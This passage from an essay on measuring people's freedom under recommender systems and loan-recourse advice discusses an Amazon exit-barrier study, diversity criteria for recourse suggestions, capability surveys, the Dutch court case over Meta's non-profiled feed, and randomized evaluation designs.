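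2. Work out her usual range, which runs from two standard deviations below her recent average score to two above it.
3. Find the times when her score went from above this range to below it. The method treats each one as a change of preference.
4. Add up her scores in the periods between. The total is the barrier to exit.

Suppose a reader's range for crime stays between 3 and 20, and her scores are 22, 15, 10, 5 and 2. Her barrier is the sum of the scores inside that range, 15 + 10 + 5 = 30. Another reader with the same range has scores of 22, 9 and 2, so her barrier is only 9.

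After adjusting for how many ratings people made, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years. The analysis covered more than 50,000 of the roughly 15 million users in the full dataset, and included only those with more than twenty ratings and a recorded change of preference. Rystrøm acknowledges that the result therefore can't be generalised to all Amazon customers.

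This selection is a problem for measuring freedom because it leaves out the people who are most stuck. A reader who wanted to get away from crime novels but never managed it has no completed exit, so the method can't measure her barrier. The method also leaves out anyone who switched at once, because it needs at least one period between the start and end of a switch.

It's also unclear what the 43% measures. Amazon's recommender relies heavily on purchases and browsing, which outsiders can't see, and the dataset contains no recommendations. Some readers may lose interest more gradually than others. The barrier is a sum of stars, so it would also rise by 10% if everyone's ratings rose by 10%. Rystrøm says the study is no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

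A better test would start with people who want a change and measure what they have to do to get it. The true-crime listener could ask for more music, and researchers could record how many taps and days pass before music makes up four of her ten recommendations, or whether she gives up first. Rystrøm suggests using automated accounts to test systems directly, which would make platforms easier to compare. But those tests would leave out a large part of the barrier, which is that people get tired and forget what they were trying to do.

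### Time and resources in recourse advice

For someone refused a loan, the equivalent of reachability is whether any advice would work. Engineers can test this with recourse algorithms, but the workable advice may still offer little choice. A survey that Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite found that only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms were designed to give diverse suggestions. These mostly measured diversity by the distance between the suggested profiles.

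Such distances can mislead. Suppose a system recommends that an applicant qualify as a bookkeeper, a welder or a dental nurse. The resulting profiles are quite different, but each course takes two years and costs $6,000. If she has neither the time nor the money, the three suggestions are no more use to her than one.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore propose two other criteria, time and resources. A list should include quicker and slower routes, and allow for things that will become possible later, for instance when an applicant's children are old enough to look after themselves. It should also include both routes that need a lot of money, energy or help and routes that need little. Existing methods often estimate difficulty from how common a feature is in the data, which ignores conversion factors such as a single parent's need to pay for childcare during a course.

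To apply these criteria, an auditor could calculate the percentage of refused applicants who have at least one route they could finish within three months, within a year and within three years. The auditor could do the same for routes that cost less than $500 and for routes that don't require any free evenings. Joan's two open routes to a loan, for example, would take her 16 months and two years, so she would count only in the three-year group. The percentages would be only as reliable as the auditor's information about each applicant's circumstances.

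A longer list can raise these percentages but, through option overload, leave applicants less able to act on any suggestion. To find a good length, researchers could randomly assign applicants lists of two, five or twenty suggestions, then check a month later how many can name a route open to them and explain the first step. An applicant might be impressed by twenty suggestions and never start on any of them. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien stress that such studies should test whether the list captures what people can do, not how much they trust the system.

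### Asking people what they are able to do

Researchers in health and development have measured capabilities for years, often through proxies. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses income per head, education and life expectancy to compare countries. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest that designers could use such proxies to estimate what advice people can carry out. The right proxy depends on the capability. For older people's ability to get around by public transport, they point to an area's population density and its residents' physical ability.

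Proxies work better for groups than for individuals. An applicant with a degree and a good income may have no free evenings because she cares for her father, and only she can report that. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also cite work that adapts the capability approach to measuring outcomes in mental health research. In that setting, what a patient feels able to do can matter as much as what she has done.

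A survey has to ask about ability separately from behaviour. "How often did you see friends last month?" measures a functioning. "Could you have seen them more often if you had wanted to?" comes closer to measuring the capability, because it distinguishes someone who likes being alone from someone who isn't free to see friends. A survey about recommenders should also separate what Stray and colleagues call "control", a user's power over the recommender, from what they call "agency", her power over other parts of her life. A job site might give her more control by letting her filter vacancies in a dozen ways, without making her any more able to get work.

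The 2025 and 2026 experiments on X and on the imitation YouTube site measured attitudes and choices rather than capabilities. Researchers could easily add a few capability questions at the beginning and end of such an experiment, such as whether people can stop scrolling when they mean to.

The answers would need checking, though. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, buttons that do nothing, made users more satisfied. Other users failed to notice even large effects from working controls. Researchers should therefore ask a listener whether she could get more music from the app and then ask her to do it. If she says yes but fails, she lacks control she thinks she has. If she succeeds after saying no, the app may need a clearer label more than a new feature.

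### A feed that kept switching back

A legal dispute in the Netherlands shows why a test should continue after the user has pressed the button. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, the analysis of data about the user, to select posts. Facebook and Instagram both had one, but in September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, because users' choice of this feed didn't last.

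*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's complaints that the option was hard to find and that the platforms returned to the profiled feed when a user started a new session or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. It held that moving between sections isn't a deliberate decision to go back to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue".

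The effort of switching feeds is easy to underestimate. Suppose a user opens the app ten times a day and needs two taps to change feeds. Keeping the feed she wants for a week takes 140 taps if the app resets each time she opens it, and two if it remembers her choice. An auditor who checked only whether the option existed would pass both versions. A more useful measure is the share of her time on the app, after she first chooses a feed, that she spends in that feed. If the app resets and she forgets to switch feeds in half of her visits, and all visits are about equally long, that share is about 50%.

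The court ordered Meta to make the choice persist and to make the option easy to reach on specified pages. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld these orders on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had changed the apps, though about 4% of users were still waiting for the changes.

The appeal left two questions about usability that researchers could test. Bits of Freedom argued that users might not realise that a small downward arrow leads to the other feed. The judges thought it plausible enough that users would realise this, because such arrows commonly open menus. Researchers could check by asking a sample of users to switch feeds and timing them. The group had also complained that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions. The judges didn't assess this complaint, because the group had not attached a legal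 claim to it. The complaint matters a great deal for measuring freedom, since a user who has to give up other things she values to avoid profiling has a worse option than one who gives up only the profiling.

Even checking compliance was difficult. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (Bits of Freedom, 2026) describes months of repeated testing. Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different users, so testers often couldn't tell whether they had found a violation, a bug or an experiment. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders.

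Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was still pending in August. A spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* said the company was confident that it complied with the Act. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, the version used in the rest of the EU could return there.

Fabbri also asks whether people will use this control. By the capability standard, the option can be valuable even if few do, but low use could also mean that people don't know about the unprofiled feed or find switching too much trouble. Researchers could test this by showing a clear prompt to a random half of users. If many more users in that half switch and stay, not knowing about the feed or the trouble of switching was probably holding the others back. If they try the unprofiled feed and then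 return to the profiled one, researchers should ask whether they prefer the profiled feed's posts or missed something else that only it offers.

### A practical evaluation

These measurements are most useful together because each covers something the others miss. The table lists what researchers could record for the podcast app and for a bank that advises applicants it has refused.

| Stage | Podcast app | Bank's advice |
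|---|---|---|
| Before | What the listener likes, which changes of taste she would welcome, and whether she can find and play something different | Which routes the applicant knows about, and how much time, money and help she has |
| During | Every list she sees, what she picks, and each attempt to change the list, including how long the change lasts | The advice she gets, the routes she starts, why she stops, and any change in the bank's rules |
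| After | What she picks from a menu that is the same for everyone, how she does on the same tasks, and whether she is glad of any change in taste | Whether she can name a route open to her and begin it, and whether the bank approves those who finish |

The researchers should work with current and former users to choose the tasks and the capabilities that matter before seeing any results. Otherwise a company could choose the tasks its app did well on.

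Since people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, the best comparison is between randomly assigned groups. For the app, one group could keep the present recommender, another could use the same recommender with controls whose settings last, and a third could get a list that isn't personalised. Comparing the first group with the second would test the controls, and comparing it with the third would test personalisation. The study should include new listeners, because switching a recommender off may not undo its effects on people who have used it for years.

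In an experiment, a bank could send every applicant its usual letter and give a random half a second list with quicker and cheaper routes. Leaving some applicants without advice would be unfair.

Whether a recommendation seems to have helped someone can depend on what it is compared with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes recommending an outing only if the user's expected regret is low. The paper describes regret as a comparison with what the user would have chosen on her own, but its formula uses the best option available. Suppose the system sends her to a restaurant worth 6 to her after the cost of travel. She would otherwise have gone to a café worth 5, and the best place in the city is worth 9. The formula gives a regret of 3, even though the recommendation left her better off by 1. The researchers used a simulation because nobody can observe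 what the same person would have done without the recommendation. A real experiment can estimate, imperfectly, what people choose on average without recommendations by withholding them from a randomly chosen group.

Suppose researchers ask listeners to get at least four music programmes into their ten recommendations within five minutes, and to keep them there until the next day. In this invented example, 70% succeed at the start in each of two groups. After six months, 50% succeed with the present app and 68% with lasting controls, so the lasting controls made a difference of 18 percentage points. If we looked only at the present app, we would blame it for the full fall of 20 points, although success also fell by 2 points in the other group. If both groups rate their recommendations at 8 out of 10, a test of satisfaction would not show the difference between them.

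The researchers also need to break down the averages. A fall from 70% to 50% could mean that 20% of listeners lost the ability and nobody gained it, or that 30% lost it and 10% gained it. Since the researchers tested the same people twice, they can count and identify the people in each group. If most of those who lost the ability had little education or poor eyesight, the app may need a different remedy from one that would help the average listener.

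Researchers should also follow everyone they assigned to a group, including those who stop using the app. A listener may quit because she couldn't get her music back, and dropping her from the results would make the app look better, much as the Amazon data leave out readers who never escaped a category. Or she may quit easily because she found something she liked more. Her record on the app ends the same way in both cases, so researchers have to ask her why she left.
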